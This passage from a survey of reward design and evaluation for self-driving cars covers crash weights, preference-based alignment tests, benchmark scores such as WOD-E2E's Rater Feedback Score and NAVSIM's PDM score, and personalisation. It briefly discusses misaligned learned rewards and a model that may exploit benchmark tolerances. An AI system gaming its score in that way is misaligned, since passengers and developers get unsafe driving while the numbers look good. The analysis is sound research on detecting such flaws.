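The true weights do poorly on the second check, however. If a good trip scores 1 for progress, 0.2 for closeness and 0.1 for braking, it totals 0.75. The ratio p/(1 − p) is then 0.5/0.75, and on a 10 km trip the indifference point is one crash per 12 km. These weights describe the person's choices between ordinary drives well, but closeness is a poor proxy for a collision, so the reward needs a separate crash feature. Its weight must be about −7,500 to keep the car parked unless it can drive 100,000 km per crash.

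Comparisons between clips can't supply that number, because almost everyone rejects the clip with a crash, whatever weight the reward gives crashes. Designers could ask about gambles instead, but few people can reliably judge a one-in-a-million chance. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing the whole reward in money, so that designers could use figures governments already have. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one death at $11.6 million. People could dispute a crash weight based on such a figure, but it would at least come from a public decision about risk rather than from viewers' impressions of clips.

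A learned reward can also treat a means as an end. For example, someone may prefer a clip in which the car moves into the passing lane, because this lets it overtake a truck. If the learned reward credits being in that lane, the car could stay there long after it has passed the truck. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that, in a small constructed example, even slight confusion of means with ends can produce severely misaligned behaviour. Comparing the rewards for complete trips can catch the error. For instance, a trip in which the car passes the truck, returns to its lane and takes its exit should score higher than one in which it stays in the passing lane and misses the exit.

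### A driving test made of preferences

Knox and colleagues test rewards against views that nearly everyone shares, while Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, try to test whether a reward fits a particular person. They aim for something like a short driving test that the designer prepares once and can then give to any car. They call a car aligned with a person if its driving is the best possible under that person's reward.

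Each question shows two trajectories, and the person's preference limits what the weights can be. Suppose someone would rather follow the truck than overtake it. Following makes 0.4 less progress, with 0.4 less closeness and 0.2 less hardest braking. If the choice reflects the person's reward, the weights must satisfy

−0.4 × w(progress) − 0.4 × w(closeness) − 0.2 × w(braking) > 0

This inequality rules out half of all possible sets of weights, because reversing every sign in a set that satisfies it gives a set that doesn't. Each further answer adds another inequality. A car passes the test if its weights satisfy all of them, which means it ranks every pair as the person did.

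Suppose the weights on closeness and braking are already known to be −1 and −0.5, and the person's true weight on progress is 1. The table shows how the cuts combine, using the truck scene, the merging scene and the emptier road from earlier examples.

| Scene | The person's choice | What it implies for the weight on progress | Difference in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | Follow | Below 1.25 | 0.10 |
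| Merging | Go ahead | Above 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Emptier road | Overtake | Above 0.25 | 0.30 |

The question about the emptier road is redundant. Any weight above 0.83 is also above 0.25, so a car that gets the merging question right can't get this one wrong. Brown and colleagues first discard near-duplicate questions, whose differences in features point in almost exactly the same direction. They then find redundant questions with linear programming, a standard method for maximising a sum under constraints. For each question, the program looks for weights that satisfy all the others but violate that one. If there aren't any, the question is redundant.

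Brown and colleagues prove that a suitable set of preference questions can verify alignment exactly when the person and the car judge driving by the same features and the car always acts on its reward. They also prove that no finite number of observations can verify alignment exactly if the car's reward is hidden and we assume nothing about how it chooses its actions. A car acting at random might do the right thing every time it was observed. This is a good reason to test the reward itself when the manufacturer can provide it.

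Another of their proofs uses gambles with odds close to the indifference point. It assumes a tester who can build artificial worlds in which the car must choose, in every situation, between staying where it is and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst situation. The odds are slightly below the indifference point in one world, where the car should stay, and slightly above it in the other, where it should gamble. If the car chooses correctly throughout both worlds, its reward is close enough to the person's for any world with the same situations and the same true reward. Brown and colleagues count this as two questions, but each covers the car's choice in every possible situation, and the tester must already know the person's reward.

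### Approximate alignment

Exact alignment is stricter than most passengers need. In the merging scene, a car that drops back loses only 0.05 of the person's reward, which they may not notice. Brown and colleagues therefore define approximate alignment with a tolerance, ε. A car is ε-aligned if, from every starting situation, its driving earns at most ε less of the person's reward than the best possible driving would.

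Such a test leaves out every question for which the estimated difference in reward is below ε. With ε set to 0.08, it drops the merging question and keeps the other two, so any weight on progress between 0.25 and 1.25 now passes. A car with a weight of 0.3 would fail the exact test but pass this one, because it chooses wrongly only when merging, losing 0.05 of reward. A car with a weight of 0.2 still fails, because it would stay behind on the emptier road and lose 0.30.

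Nobody knows the person's true reward, so Brown and colleagues estimate the differences using the average of the weights that are still plausible after the person's answers. If the estimate is poor, the test may drop questions that matter. It may also keep questions that are too strict, because many comparisons used for learning show two mediocre trajectories that a good planner wouldn't choose. A car can rank those wrongly and still drive exactly as the person wants.

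### Six questions and a pilot

Brown and colleagues tried the method in Sadigh and colleagues' driving simulator, choosing the questions by information gain. A simulated person with known reward weights answered up to 100 questions. They turned the answers into a test and used it to check reward functions scattered around the true one, roughly half of which were aligned.

The best tests classified every reward correctly, and one of them used only six of the 100 original questions. More than 50 answers brought little further improvement. A short test can therefore be enough, but a designer might not end up with one. The researchers tried 51 tolerances and four numbers of answers in each of ten runs, and a designer with a real passenger couldn't tell which of the resulting tests were perfect. The researchers also defined "aligned" as agreeing with the true reward on a large pool of questions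 from the same simulator, so a perfect score is no evidence about scenes outside that pool, such as the one with the cyclist.

They then ran a pilot study in which they gave the human answers themselves. Accuracy peaked at 72%, compared with about 50% for guessing. They found this peak by trying different tolerances on the same data, so accuracy at that tolerance might be lower on new data.

Part of the shortfall may come from wrong labels rather than from the test. Brown and colleagues labelled a reward as aligned if the best trajectory it produced seemed reasonable to them. They call this procedure "unjustified", because a reward can produce one sensible drive and still go wrong in situations that drive never reaches. If the test rejected such a reward, the correct rejection would have been counted as an error.

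### Wrong answers and missing features

Noisy answers weaken the guarantee because each answer rules out some weights entirely. Suppose the person with a weight of 1 gets the merging question wrong and prefers to drop back. With a rationality coefficient of 5 in the usual choice formula, this happens 44% of the time. The wrong answer implies a weight below 0.83, which makes the correct answer to the truck question (below 1.25) redundant, so the computer discards the correct answer and keeps the wrong one. The finished test passes weights from 0.25 to 0.83 and rejects a car with exactly the person's weights.

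A tolerance helps because it first removes the close questions, which people most often get wrong. In the pilot, accuracy rose at first as the tolerance grew, because the test stopped failing good reward functions over noisy answers. Above a tolerance of about 1, the test began to pass too many bad reward functions. A designer who worries more about passing a bad reward function than rejecting a good one would choose a lower tolerance than the most accurate one.

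If neither the test nor the car's reward includes a feature such as hardest braking, the test can't check it, and a car that brakes far too hard will pass. The person's answers may also seem inconsistent. The passenger from the earlier example follows the truck only to avoid harder braking. Without that feature, the passenger's weight on progress seems to be below 1 in that scene but above 1 on a road where overtaking takes no extra braking, so no car can pass both questions.

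Such a contradiction is useful if someone notices it. It could come from a missing feature or a simple mistake. Asking both questions again would help to tell which, since a mistake should often disappear and the effect of braking should not. Brown and colleagues point out that features can be complicated functions learned from data, that robots can sometimes detect when their features fail to explain a person's behaviour, and that a test with imperfect features may still be useful. These points are reasonable, but with imperfect features the proof no longer applies, and passing the test means only that the car agreed with the person on the questions asked.

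### Scores for partial agreement

Both the crash test and the driving test end in a pass or a fail. A designer who is still adjusting a reward would like to know whether the latest change made it better. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, provide a score for this, the trajectory alignment coefficient. It takes the pairs that a person has ranked and, if there are no ties, calculates

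(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The result runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. The pairs can include gambles as well as single trajectories. In the paper's example, a safe arrival is worth 10, parking 0 and a crash −50, and the fourth option is a gamble that arrives safely 90% of the time and crashes otherwise. The gamble averages 4, so the reward ranks it above parking, but a person would probably rather stay parked than accept a one in ten chance of a crash. The other five pairs agree, so the result is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

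This example also shows the score's main weakness, which is that it counts every disagreement equally. One disagreement among six pairs gives 0.67 whether it concerns a likely crash or two nearly equal ways of changing lane. A designer who saw only the number might accept the reward as mostly right. For safety, the score can supplement but not replace a list of pairs on which the reward must never disagree.

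Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the score helps designers choose between two rewards in a small grid game. When eleven people with experience in reinforcement learning saw only the reward functions, they picked the one that led to better play in 65% of cases. The figure was 93% when they also saw the score. The score used a ranking based on the game's own measure of success, so the ranking had none of the inconsistency of a person's judgements.

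A follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), gave 11 practitioners the harder job of setting the weights themselves, eight in all, for landing a simulated spacecraft. Policies trained on the rewards of the six who saw the score landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was significant in a one-sided test (p = .042), but in groups this small, a couple of unusually skilled participants could account for much of it. Those who saw the score still adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

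To save this effort, the same researchers had a computer search for weights that maximise a smoothed version of the score. The standard method's penalty for contradicting an answer keeps growing with the size of the contradiction, whereas the new method's penalty levels off, so a few answers that the reward can't explain don't stop the weights from fitting the rest. The researchers prove that, in the limit where the smoothing disappears, random mistakes leave the best weights unchanged as long as each pair is more likely to get a right answer than a wrong one. The proof doesn't cover a viewer who consistently misjudges hard braking. The method also reduces the influence of the answers that might reveal a missing feature.

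They tried it in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, using preferences derived from lap times and driving statistics. For a fast style, the new method learned a weight of 7.0 on progress and its laps averaged 271 seconds, compared with 0.5 and 278 seconds for the standard method. For an aggressive style, they labelled drives with more collisions and more trips off the track as more aggressive. Both methods then learned a collision penalty close to zero, which fits those preferences. On a public road, a car with that reward would have little reason to avoid hitting another vehicle except the progress it would lose. The comparison with a parked car would reveal this before anyone used the reward to drive a car.

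## Human-rated trajectories as benchmarks for driving models

The preference tests in the previous section require a reward function, but many newer driving models don't have one that anyone could inspect. An end-to-end model, for example, turns camera images directly into a planned trajectory. Developers compare such models on benchmarks, which are shared sets of recorded traffic scenes with a rule for scoring each plan. The rule works much like a reward function, because developers select and train their models to score well on it.

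### Distance from one recorded drive

The simplest rule scores a plan by its average displacement error, which is the mean distance between the planned positions and the recorded driver's positions at the same moments. A perfect score is 0.

Scoring a plan by its distance from the recorded trajectory works badly when there is more than one good way to drive. Suppose a box lies in the road and the recorded driver steered 1.5 metres to the left of it. A plan that steers 1.5 metres to the right is just as good, but it is 3 metres from the recorded position when it passes the box. A plan that drives straight into the box is only 1.5 metres away, so it gets the better score. In the truck scene, if the recorded driver stayed behind, the penalty for a car that overtakes grows with every metre it gains.

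*MTR-VP* (Keskar, Trivedi and Greer, 2025) makes the same point by separating prediction from planning. A prediction has one correct answer, because the car went only one way, but several plans can be equally good. The paper also reports that its model, which planned five seconds of driving from camera images and the car's recent motion, had a very similar displacement error when given blank images. A car's recent motion is a good guide to where it will be a few seconds later, so a model can apparently do fairly well on this measure without seeing the road.

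### A crowd of drivers

In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) asked people to compare drives instead. They built 92 traffic scenes in a simulator, with 576 ways of driving through them. Sixty-five people recruited online watched pairs of videos of the same scene and picked the more reasonable driving. Each had driven more than 20,000 miles in North America and had passed a test on easy pairs. The researchers collected 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs, or about 24 per pair.

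With that many answers, we can see how far people agree. In 45% of the pairs, more than nine in ten people chose the same drive. In 11%, the split was 60 to 40 or closer.

The researchers then tested several ways of predicting the crowd's ranking from how badly each drive broke 14 rules, such as staying in lane and keeping clear of parked cars. Logistic regression, the usual formula for modelling choices, was right for 79.1% of pairs. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 82.3%. The median participant agreed with the crowd's ranking 84.1% of the time.

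Experts had also written a rulebook without seeing the answers. It ranks the rules by priority, and the better drive is the one whose most serious violation is of a lower-priority rule. If both drives' most serious violations are of the same rule, the drive with the smaller violation is better. The rulebook leaves some pairs unranked, and with a small decision tree to settle those, it was right for 78.4% of pairs.

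These percentages are close, but the methods make very different mistakes. In one pair of videos, the car hits a pedestrian in one and a vehicle in the other. Of 34 people, 29 preferred the collision with the vehicle, but logistic regression and the random forest both ranked hitting the pedestrian as better. The rulebook can't make this mistake, because avoiding pedestrians is its first priority. But it misranked a pair in which the car strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road in one video and passed far too close to a vehicle in the other. All 14 people preferred the first video, but the rulebook ranked it lower because driving on the correct side has priority over leaving enough room.

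### Waymo's rare scenes and its raters

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger benchmark, which Waymo released for end-to-end models. It contains 4,021 short recordings of rare situations, such as a cyclist losing control or furniture lying in the road. Software searched Waymo's driving logs for these situations using hand-written rules and a language model, and people then checked the results. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of driving, the software kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Reviewers kept about 30% of that, or roughly 0.03% of the original driving.

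The rating has four steps:

1. A labeller watches the recording and marks the critical moment, when the problem is visible and the car has just begun to respond.
2. A prediction model generates up to 64 possible trajectories for the next five seconds, and software reduces them to a varied set, usually fewer than 12.
3. A trained rater picks three of these. At least one must be appropriate driving, and the others should show different behaviour that may be worse.
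4. The rater scores each of the three from 0 to 10.

Every trajectory starts with 10 points. The rater takes off 2 points for a safety violation, a legal violation or a late reaction, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or for inefficient driving, such as hesitating or changing lanes without need. Raters may take off more when several faults occur together. The best of the three trajectories always has at least 6 points, which Xu and colleagues regard as the minimum for safe and feasible driving.

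These deductions are hand-chosen weights, like those in a hand-written reward. If raters apply them literally, a trajectory whose only fault is a near miss scores 8 points, the same as a safe one that brakes needlessly and then hesitates. A trajectory with all five faults would still score 2, so any lower score depends on the rater's discretion.

Raters also know more than a driver would, because they can step forward through the recording and see what the other road users did next. If a trajectory pulls out in front of a car that happened to slow down, the rater sees that it worked out well, although the driver would have been taking a risk. The recorded cars can't react to the new trajectory, so the rater has to imagine whether their drivers would have braked for it.

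### The Rater Feedback Score

A model's plan will rarely coincide with one of the three rated trajectories, so the benchmark needs a rule for the plans in between. The Rater Feedback Score compares positions at 3 and 5 seconds. For a trajectory with rating s, the plan earns

s × 0.1^max(e − 1, 0)

where e is the plan's distance from the rated trajectory divided by the tolerance. The rule calculates this ratio separately along the road and across it, and e is the larger of the two. A plan within both tolerances gets the full rating. A plan at twice the tolerance gets a tenth of it.

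At 3 seconds, the tolerance is 4 metres along the road and 1 metre across it. At 5 seconds, it is 7.2 and 1.8 metres. These values apply if the rated trajectory starts at 11 metres per second (40 km/h) or more. Below 1.4 metres per second they are half as large, and for a speed v in between, the rule multiplies them by

0.5 + 0.5 × (v − 1.4) / 9.6

At each of the two times, the rule takes the highest of the plan's three scores. It then averages the two results and raises any average below 4 to 4.

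Suppose a car is travelling at 6.2 metres per second behind a slow truck, and a rater gives 9 points for overtaking, 6 for following and 3 for stopping in the road. At that speed the multiplier is 0.75, so the tolerances are 3 metres lengthwise and 0.75 metres sideways at 3 seconds, and 5.4 metres lengthwise and 1.35 metres sideways at 5 seconds. The table assumes that the three rated trajectories are far enough apart that only one of them affects each plan's score.

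| Plan | At 3 s | At 5 s | Average | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtakes, within tolerance | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Follows, within tolerance | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Overtakes more slowly, 3.6 m behind the rated position at 3 s and 8.1 m behind at 5 s | 5.7 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Stops in the road, exactly as rated | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Swerves onto the pavement, far from all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

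The slow overtaking plan is outside every tolerance at both times, yet it scores higher than a plan that perfectly matches the worst trajectory. That is reasonable, because the slow plan is close to the manoeuvre the rater liked best. The last two rows are harder to defend, because stopping in the road and swerving onto the pavement get the same score. Both get the minimum of 4, which applies to every plan. The minimum stops sensible plans that the raters happened not to include from scoring too low, but it also raises the scores of terrible plans.

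The minimum score of 4 also encourages a model to take risks. Suppose the model can't tell whether there is an oncoming car, and raters would give overtaking a 9 if the road is clear and a 0 if it isn't, but would give following a 6 either way. The minimum raises the 0 to a 4, so overtaking has the higher average score if the chance that the road is clear is above 40%. Without the minimum, the chance would have to be above 67%. This is the same calculation as the indifference point for a crash, except that the minimum makes the failure count as less serious than the raters judged it to be.

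A plan can hit a pedestrian and still be within the tolerances. Suppose the best-rated trajectory starts at 11 metres per second, brakes steadily at 2.2 m/s² and stops after 27.5 metres, 3 metres short of a pedestrian. Another plan starts at the same speed but brakes at 1.8 m/s². After 5 seconds it is still moving and has covered 32.5 metres, so it has hit the pedestrian. But it is only 1.8 metres ahead of the best-rated trajectory at 3 seconds and 5 metres ahead at 5 seconds. Both gaps are within the tolerances, so it gets the same score as the plan that stopped.

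Xu and colleagues checked the score by improving a model in ways that ought to help, such as training it on rare scenes and giving it more cameras. Its score rose from 7.14 to 7.39. They also compared 19 models submitted by other teams and found only a mild relation between the rater score and displacement error. One model had one of the lowest displacement errors but a rater score well below most of the others. To find out which measure is closer to people's judgement, the researchers would need raters to score the models' own plans.

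In October 2025, the best Rater Feedback Score among the models described was 7.986, by a model called Poutine. Scores range from 4 to 10, so this is about two thirds of the way up the range. Poutine's developers had used the score as the reward in training, so the model may have learned to exploit the score's tolerances as well as to drive the way raters like.

### Rules compared with people's preferences

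Another widely used benchmark, NAVSIM, doesn't need raters. It simulates a few seconds of a plan among recorded traffic that doesn't react, and calculates a predictive driver model score, or PDM score. Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, give the formula for its first version:

PDM score = 100 × C × A × (5P + 5T + 2F) / 12

Each letter stands for a value between 0 and 1. C is for avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, A for staying on the drivable area, P for progress relative to a reference planner, T for time to collision and F for comfort. C and A multiply everything else, so progress cannot make up for a crash that is the car's fault.

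Among safe plans, however, a faster plan always scores higher. In the truck scene, if both plans are safe and comfortable, overtaking with a progress of 1 scores 100 and following with a progress of 0.6 scores 83. Overtaking therefore scores higher even when the passenger would rather stay behind the truck.

*DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined an extended version of the score, which adds lane keeping, traffic lights and other rules. The trained human drivers who had made the recordings averaged only 90 out of 100 in the test scenes, losing points particularly on progress and lane keeping. The lane-keeping rule gives 0 to a car that stays more than half a metre from the lane's centre for over two seconds, so a driver who moves over to pass a stopped vehicle can fail it.

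They then collected pairs of trajectories in scenes where the human driver lost points under the rules. Each pair consists of the recorded human drive and a trajectory from a large prepared set. In 663 of the 1,166 test pairs, one trajectory keeps its lane and the other makes more progress. In the remaining 503, the only difference is that the human drove more slowly. The extended score matched the human label for 41.4% of the pairs, which is worse than chance. The researchers had looked for scenes where the score was likely to fail, so this figure doesn't show how well it does in ordinary traffic.

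Song and colleagues trained DriveCritic, a vision-language model that takes in images and text, to pick the better trajectory of a pair. *DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) instead uses such a model to mark each of seven rules as useful or questionable for the scene, and ordinary software then calculates the score from the useful ones. If a stopped truck blocks the lane, the model can mark lane keeping as questionable while the software still checks precisely for collisions.

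Sun and colleagues tested DriveJudge on 862 of Song's pairs after removing those they considered too ambiguous. The table shows how often each method agreed with the labels.

| Method | All 1,166 pairs | 862 remaining pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Extended PDM score | 41.4% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5, without special training | 55.2% | 55.2% |
| DriveCritic | 76.0% | 76.3% |
| Displacement from the recorded drive | 78.2% | 70.5% |
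| DriveJudge | – | 82.8% |

The 78.2% follows from Song's label counts. Displacement error always picks the recorded human drive, because that drive's distance from itself is zero, and the labels favoured the recorded drive in 912 of the 1,166 pairs. This crude measure therefore does better than DriveCritic on DriveCritic's own test, but it has an unfair advantage because one trajectory in every pair is the recording it measures against. It would not have that advantage when choosing between two models' plans.

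### Whose judgement the labels record

Sun and colleagues say that GPT-4 labelled these pairs and people verified them. But Song and colleagues, who made the dataset, say that their paper's main author labelled the whole test set and that GPT-5 labelled only some of the training pairs. If Song and colleagues are right, a method that agrees with 82.8% of the labels is agreeing with the judgements of one researcher, who has studied autonomous driving for more than five years and judged the pairs from pictures. They acknowledge that they didn't measure whether other people would agree with these labels. The 24 answers per pair in the earlier crowd study suggest that other people would disagree with some of them.

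Removing ambiguous pairs also changed what the test measures. Sun and colleagues say they removed pairs in which neither trajectory was clearly better, such as creeping forward and standing still. But in the published figures, displacement error was right for 70.5% of the remaining pairs, so the labels favour the human drive in 608 of them, down from 912. That drop of 304 equals the total number of pairs removed. Unless some labels changed, Song's label favoured the human driver in every removed pair.

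The labels favoured the slower human drive in 304 of the 503 pairs that differ only in progress, which is exactly the same number again. So the filter seems to have removed all of these pairs and kept the 199 in which the labels favoured the faster drive. This would also explain why the extended PDM score agreed better with the labels after filtering. The score always ranks the faster drive higher in these pairs, so it disagreed with the labels on all 304. Removing them would raise its agreement from 41.4% to 56.0%, close to the reported 56.5%.

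Many of the removed pairs may have been ambiguous to a viewer, but they are the most relevant pairs in the set to a passenger who would rather wait behind the truck. A test without them can't show whether a scoring method rates patient driving higher when people prefer it.

DriveJudge did better in a second test with different labels. Annotators watched clips of human driving that had scored badly on the rules and said whether the driving was reasonable in the circumstances. DriveJudge scored a randomly chosen reasonable clip higher than a randomly chosen unreasonable one 79% of the time, compared with 58% for the extended PDM score. This is good evidence that some rules should be overridden in some situations.

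The choice of scoring method may matter less for comparing driving models. Sun and colleagues scored eight planners with both DriveJudge and the rules. DriveJudge gave all of them higher scores, but the two methods put 27 of the 28 pairs of planners in the same order, and the other pair differed by only 0.001 on DriveJudge's scale of 0 to 1. A developer who only wanted to know which of these planners is best would have got the same answer from the rules.

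### Training on scored alternatives

The same scoring rules can supply training data. Each recording contains only one drive, so a model that learns by imitation gets no examples of the other acceptable drives. Rao and colleagues (November 2026) generate alternatives by smoothly bending and stretching the recorded trajectory. A simulator runs each alternative among the recorded traffic and calculates its PDM score. The planner learns to propose a varied set of the best alternatives, and a separate part of the planner learns to predict the score by training on both good and bad alternatives.

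The search found many acceptable drives that a single recording leaves out. About 49% of the candidate trajectories scored a perfect 100 and 34% scored 0. After further checks, the researchers kept 2.61 million good alternatives for 95,998 scenes, or about 27 per scene. Using these as training targets raised the score of the planner's chosen trajectory by 0.64 points, with the other training settings held fixed.

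A larger version scored 95.6, the highest among the planners compared in November 2026. The best extended scores in that comparison were 91.7 in the ordinary test scenes and 57.1 in a harder set where the other traffic reacts.

A PDM score of 95.6 is roughly what human drivers get. In the training scenes with good alternatives, the best alternative beat the human trajectory by 4.65 points on average. No trajectory can score more than 100, so the human drivers in those scenes averaged at most 95.35. These scenes differ from the test scenes, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that planners have little left to gain on this score from matching people more closely.

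Further gains may even take planners away from what people want. Human drives that scored below 95 almost always lost points only for lack of progress. Training on higher-scoring alternatives therefore teaches the planner to go faster than the human driver did in those scenes. Yet in Song's pairs that differed only in progress, the label favoured the slower human drive 60% of the time. No person rated Rao's alternatives, so nothing in the training would show that the human driver had a good reason to hold back.

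### Learning from takeovers

Drivers also judge the car's driving from inside it when they take over. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), also from November, used 11,162 takeovers by drivers and safety testers in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. The simplest method, training the model to copy what the driver did, would teach it to react late, because drivers often react only when the problem is already obvious. The model would also learn to abandon good manoeuvres, since drivers sometimes take over when the car's plan was fine.

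Ren and colleagues therefore look for a better trajectory at each moment in the six seconds before a takeover. Some candidates start the driver's correction 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier. Others are the model's own plans and random variations on them. A second network, the scorer, learns from people's driving to give higher scores to trajectories close to what they drove. From takeovers, it learns to score what happened around the intervention below the average of the alternatives. If the best candidate outscores the recorded trajectory by a set margin, it becomes the new training target. This changed 34% of the targets in those six seconds.

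In 587 simulated scenes reconstructed from other takeovers, the original model succeeded 70.9% of the time, a model that copied the drivers 75.3% and the new model 81.6%. Without the set margin and the six-second limit, the method replaced 78% of the targets and did slightly worse, so the recorded driving was often worth keeping, even just before a takeover.

Success in this test mainly meant avoiding collisions with road users, obstacles and kerbs. But about 36% of the raw takeover records concerned navigation, such as missing a turn, and the test doesn't show whether drivers would now take over less often. The scorer also treats every takeover as evidence against the driving that led to it, even when the driver was just nervous. Keeping the car's original plan among the candidates limits the harm from unnecessary takeovers, but the method has no direct way to detect them.

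### What a rater can't feel

Unlike a driver who takes over, the raters behind these benchmarks have not felt the car's movements. Helou and colleagues note that people find it difficult to judge comfort and speed from a simulation. Song and colleagues left comfort out of their analysis because it is subjective and hard to assess by eye. Waymo's raters take off points for sudden or unnecessary braking, but none of their five criteria covers how the ride feels or whether a safe gap feels frighteningly small.

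The Rater Feedback Score can't detect harsh braking in a new plan, even if raters notice it in the trajectories they score. The earlier trajectory brakes gently from 11 metres per second and stops after 27.5 metres. Another plan keeps its speed for a second and a half, then brakes at 6 m/s², almost three times as hard, and stops after 26.6 metres. It is about 3.2 metres from the rated position at 3 seconds and 0.9 metres from it at 5 seconds. Both distances are within the tolerances, so the two plans get the same score. Passengers' own ratings of comfort and perceived safety would differ between the two, because a passenger would barely notice the gentle braking but would be thrown against the seat belt by the harsh braking.

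A ride also lasts longer than a rated trajectory. The car replans continually, and each plan may be smooth by itself while the car keeps switching between faster and slower plans. The extended PDM score includes a measure of how well successive plans agree. When Rao and colleagues added more training data to an early version of their planner, its overall extended score in the harder test rose from 50.8 to 56.1, but the agreement between successive plans in the simulated continuations of the test scenes fell from 70.6 to 32.3.

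## Fitting the driving to one passenger

Some passengers would rather wait behind a truck and others would rather pass it, but a car that uses one reward for everybody drives them all the same way. Personalisation means basing the reward, or settings that serve the same purpose, on evidence about one person, so two people on the same road may get different driving.

### What one averaged reward loses

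Suppose that 60 of 100 passengers always want to follow the truck and 40 always want to overtake it. When their answers are pooled, the usual choice formula assumes that they all want the same thing and that any disagreement is a mistake. With a rationality coefficient of 5, a 60% preference implies that following is better by ln(1.5)/5, or about 0.08, which corresponds to a weight on progress of about 1.05. The car then stays behind the truck for everyone, which is wrong for 40 passengers. The learned reward is also wrong for the other 60, because it rates the two options as nearly equal when those passengers firmly prefer following.

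*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss with simulated users. In its highway task, one kind of user cares only about speed, another only about keeping to the right-hand lane and a third only about avoiding collisions. A single reward learned from all the answers correctly predicted 70.2% of new answers. A method that learns how users differ predicted 84.9% when it knew which answers came from the same person, and 78.7% when the answers were anonymous. In a kitchen task, one user wanted a robot arm to open the microwave and the other wanted it to move the kettle. The single reward was right 50.0% of the time in that task, the same as guessing.

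The anonymous method relies on patterns in the disagreement. The computer turns each trajectory into a list of numbers and, for every answer, subtracts the rejected trajectory's list from the chosen one's. Principal component analysis then finds a few main directions in which these differences vary. Each direction and its opposite become candidate rewards, one of which might favour faster driving and the other slower. A new user answers some comparisons (30 in one of the tests), and the computer mixes the candidates, giving more weight to those that predicted the answers well. On the highway, the method correctly predicted 78.0% of answers from kinds of user missing from the training data, almost as well as it did for kinds that were included.

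Real passengers are less extreme, and nearly all of them want to avoid a crash, so averaging their answers should do less harm than it did here. The benefit to the driving itself was also unclear. Cars trained on the anonymous method's rewards averaged 5.1 points on the highway, against 4.3 for the single reward, but the scores had a standard deviation of about 20.

Researchers have tried several other kinds of evidence about what one passenger wants, and not all of them asked people to judge the result.

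| Evidence about the passenger | Who judged the result |
|---|---|
| Their own driving, shifted towards caution or aggression | 24 people riding in a moving simulator |
| Settings they choose on a touchscreen | 14 people, who adjusted the car during a simulated ride |
| A questionnaire about distances | Nobody |
| A written profile and instructions | Ten people, who rated only its likeness to a driver's recordings |
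| Complaints | 20 people, who judged routes on video |
| Brain signals | Nobody |
| Emotion scores | Nobody, as the passengers were simulated |

### Adjusting a style

Many people want a car to drive differently from how they drive, so copying their style is only a starting point. *MAVERIC* (Schrum, Sumner and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that learns the user's style and can then shift it. A neural network turns a recording of someone's highway driving into three numbers that describe their style. It uses these numbers and the surrounding traffic to predict how fast the person would go, how closely they would follow and when they would change lanes.

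The network is also trained to predict the person's score on a questionnaire about aggressive driving, which ranges from 11 to 55. This arranges the styles so that moving the three numbers one way makes the driving more aggressive, and moving them the other way makes it more cautious.

The researchers trained the system on 30 people. Another 24 then drove in a moving simulator and were driven in four versions of their own style: a copy, one shifted 15 points towards aggression, one shifted 15 points towards caution, and one as aggressive as the copy but different in other ways. They rated the aggressive version as more aggressive than the copy and the cautious version as less aggressive. More than 20% preferred the aggressive version to the copy, and more than 25% preferred the cautious one. Making everyone's style more cautious by the same amount would therefore not suit some people.

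It is harder to know which way to shift the style for a particular person. More conscientious people tended to find the cautious version more competent than the copy, and people who described themselves as fast drivers thought better of the aggressive version. Schrum and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. They compared several personality and driving scores with several ratings from only 24 people, so some of these links may be due to chance. Giving people a short ride in each version and asking which they prefer seems more reliable than a personality test.

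"Aggression" also mostly meant speed and lane changes. Average speed rose from 54.5 mph at the cautious end to 78.6 mph at the aggressive end, on a road with a 55 mph limit, while the minimum distance to the car ahead didn't change significantly. A tailgater who asked for a more cautious version might therefore get a car that drove more slowly but followed just as closely.

Passengers can also adjust the driving themselves. In the experiment at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), where participants chose more cautious driving than their own, Shah and colleagues let them set how close the car came to the vehicle ahead before overtaking, how hard it cornered and how soon it moved back in. The cabin moved, and each change took effect at once. In an earlier study by the same group, most people settled on a stable combination of settings, and they often picked one of three presets: defensive, relaxed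 or sporty.

Letting passengers adjust the driving themselves needs no theory of how people choose, because they search for the settings they want. But they can adjust only what the screen offers, and they may not find it worth the effort. Shah and colleagues leave ratings of trust and perceived safety to future work, so their study doesn't show that people liked their own settings more than they would have liked the relaxed preset.

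### Forms and instructions

*Personalized Autonomous Driving via Optimal Control with Clearance Constraints from Questionnaires* (Lim, Kim and Kim, 2026) asks passengers directly how much room they want. Each question specifies whether one other vehicle is large or small, faster or slower than the passenger's car, and in front or behind, as well as which lane it is in and what both vehicles are doing. There are up to 216 combinations. The passenger picks a minimum distance in steps of five metres or answers "I don't care".

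The planner treats the passenger's answers as limits. It works out several manoeuvres in parallel, keeps each one within the preferred distances and chooses the one that stays closest to 60 km/h. Saving time therefore cannot make up for coming too close to another car, as it could in a weighted sum.

In simulated traffic moving at 45 km/h with gaps of 15 metres, the car always kept the preferred distances, but only by almost never changing lanes, and it averaged 45 km/h. Two planners that did not use the answers from the form averaged about 60 km/h and kept the distances 52% and 57% of the time. A passenger might have accepted a slightly smaller gap to go a third faster, but the form has no question about that trade-off.

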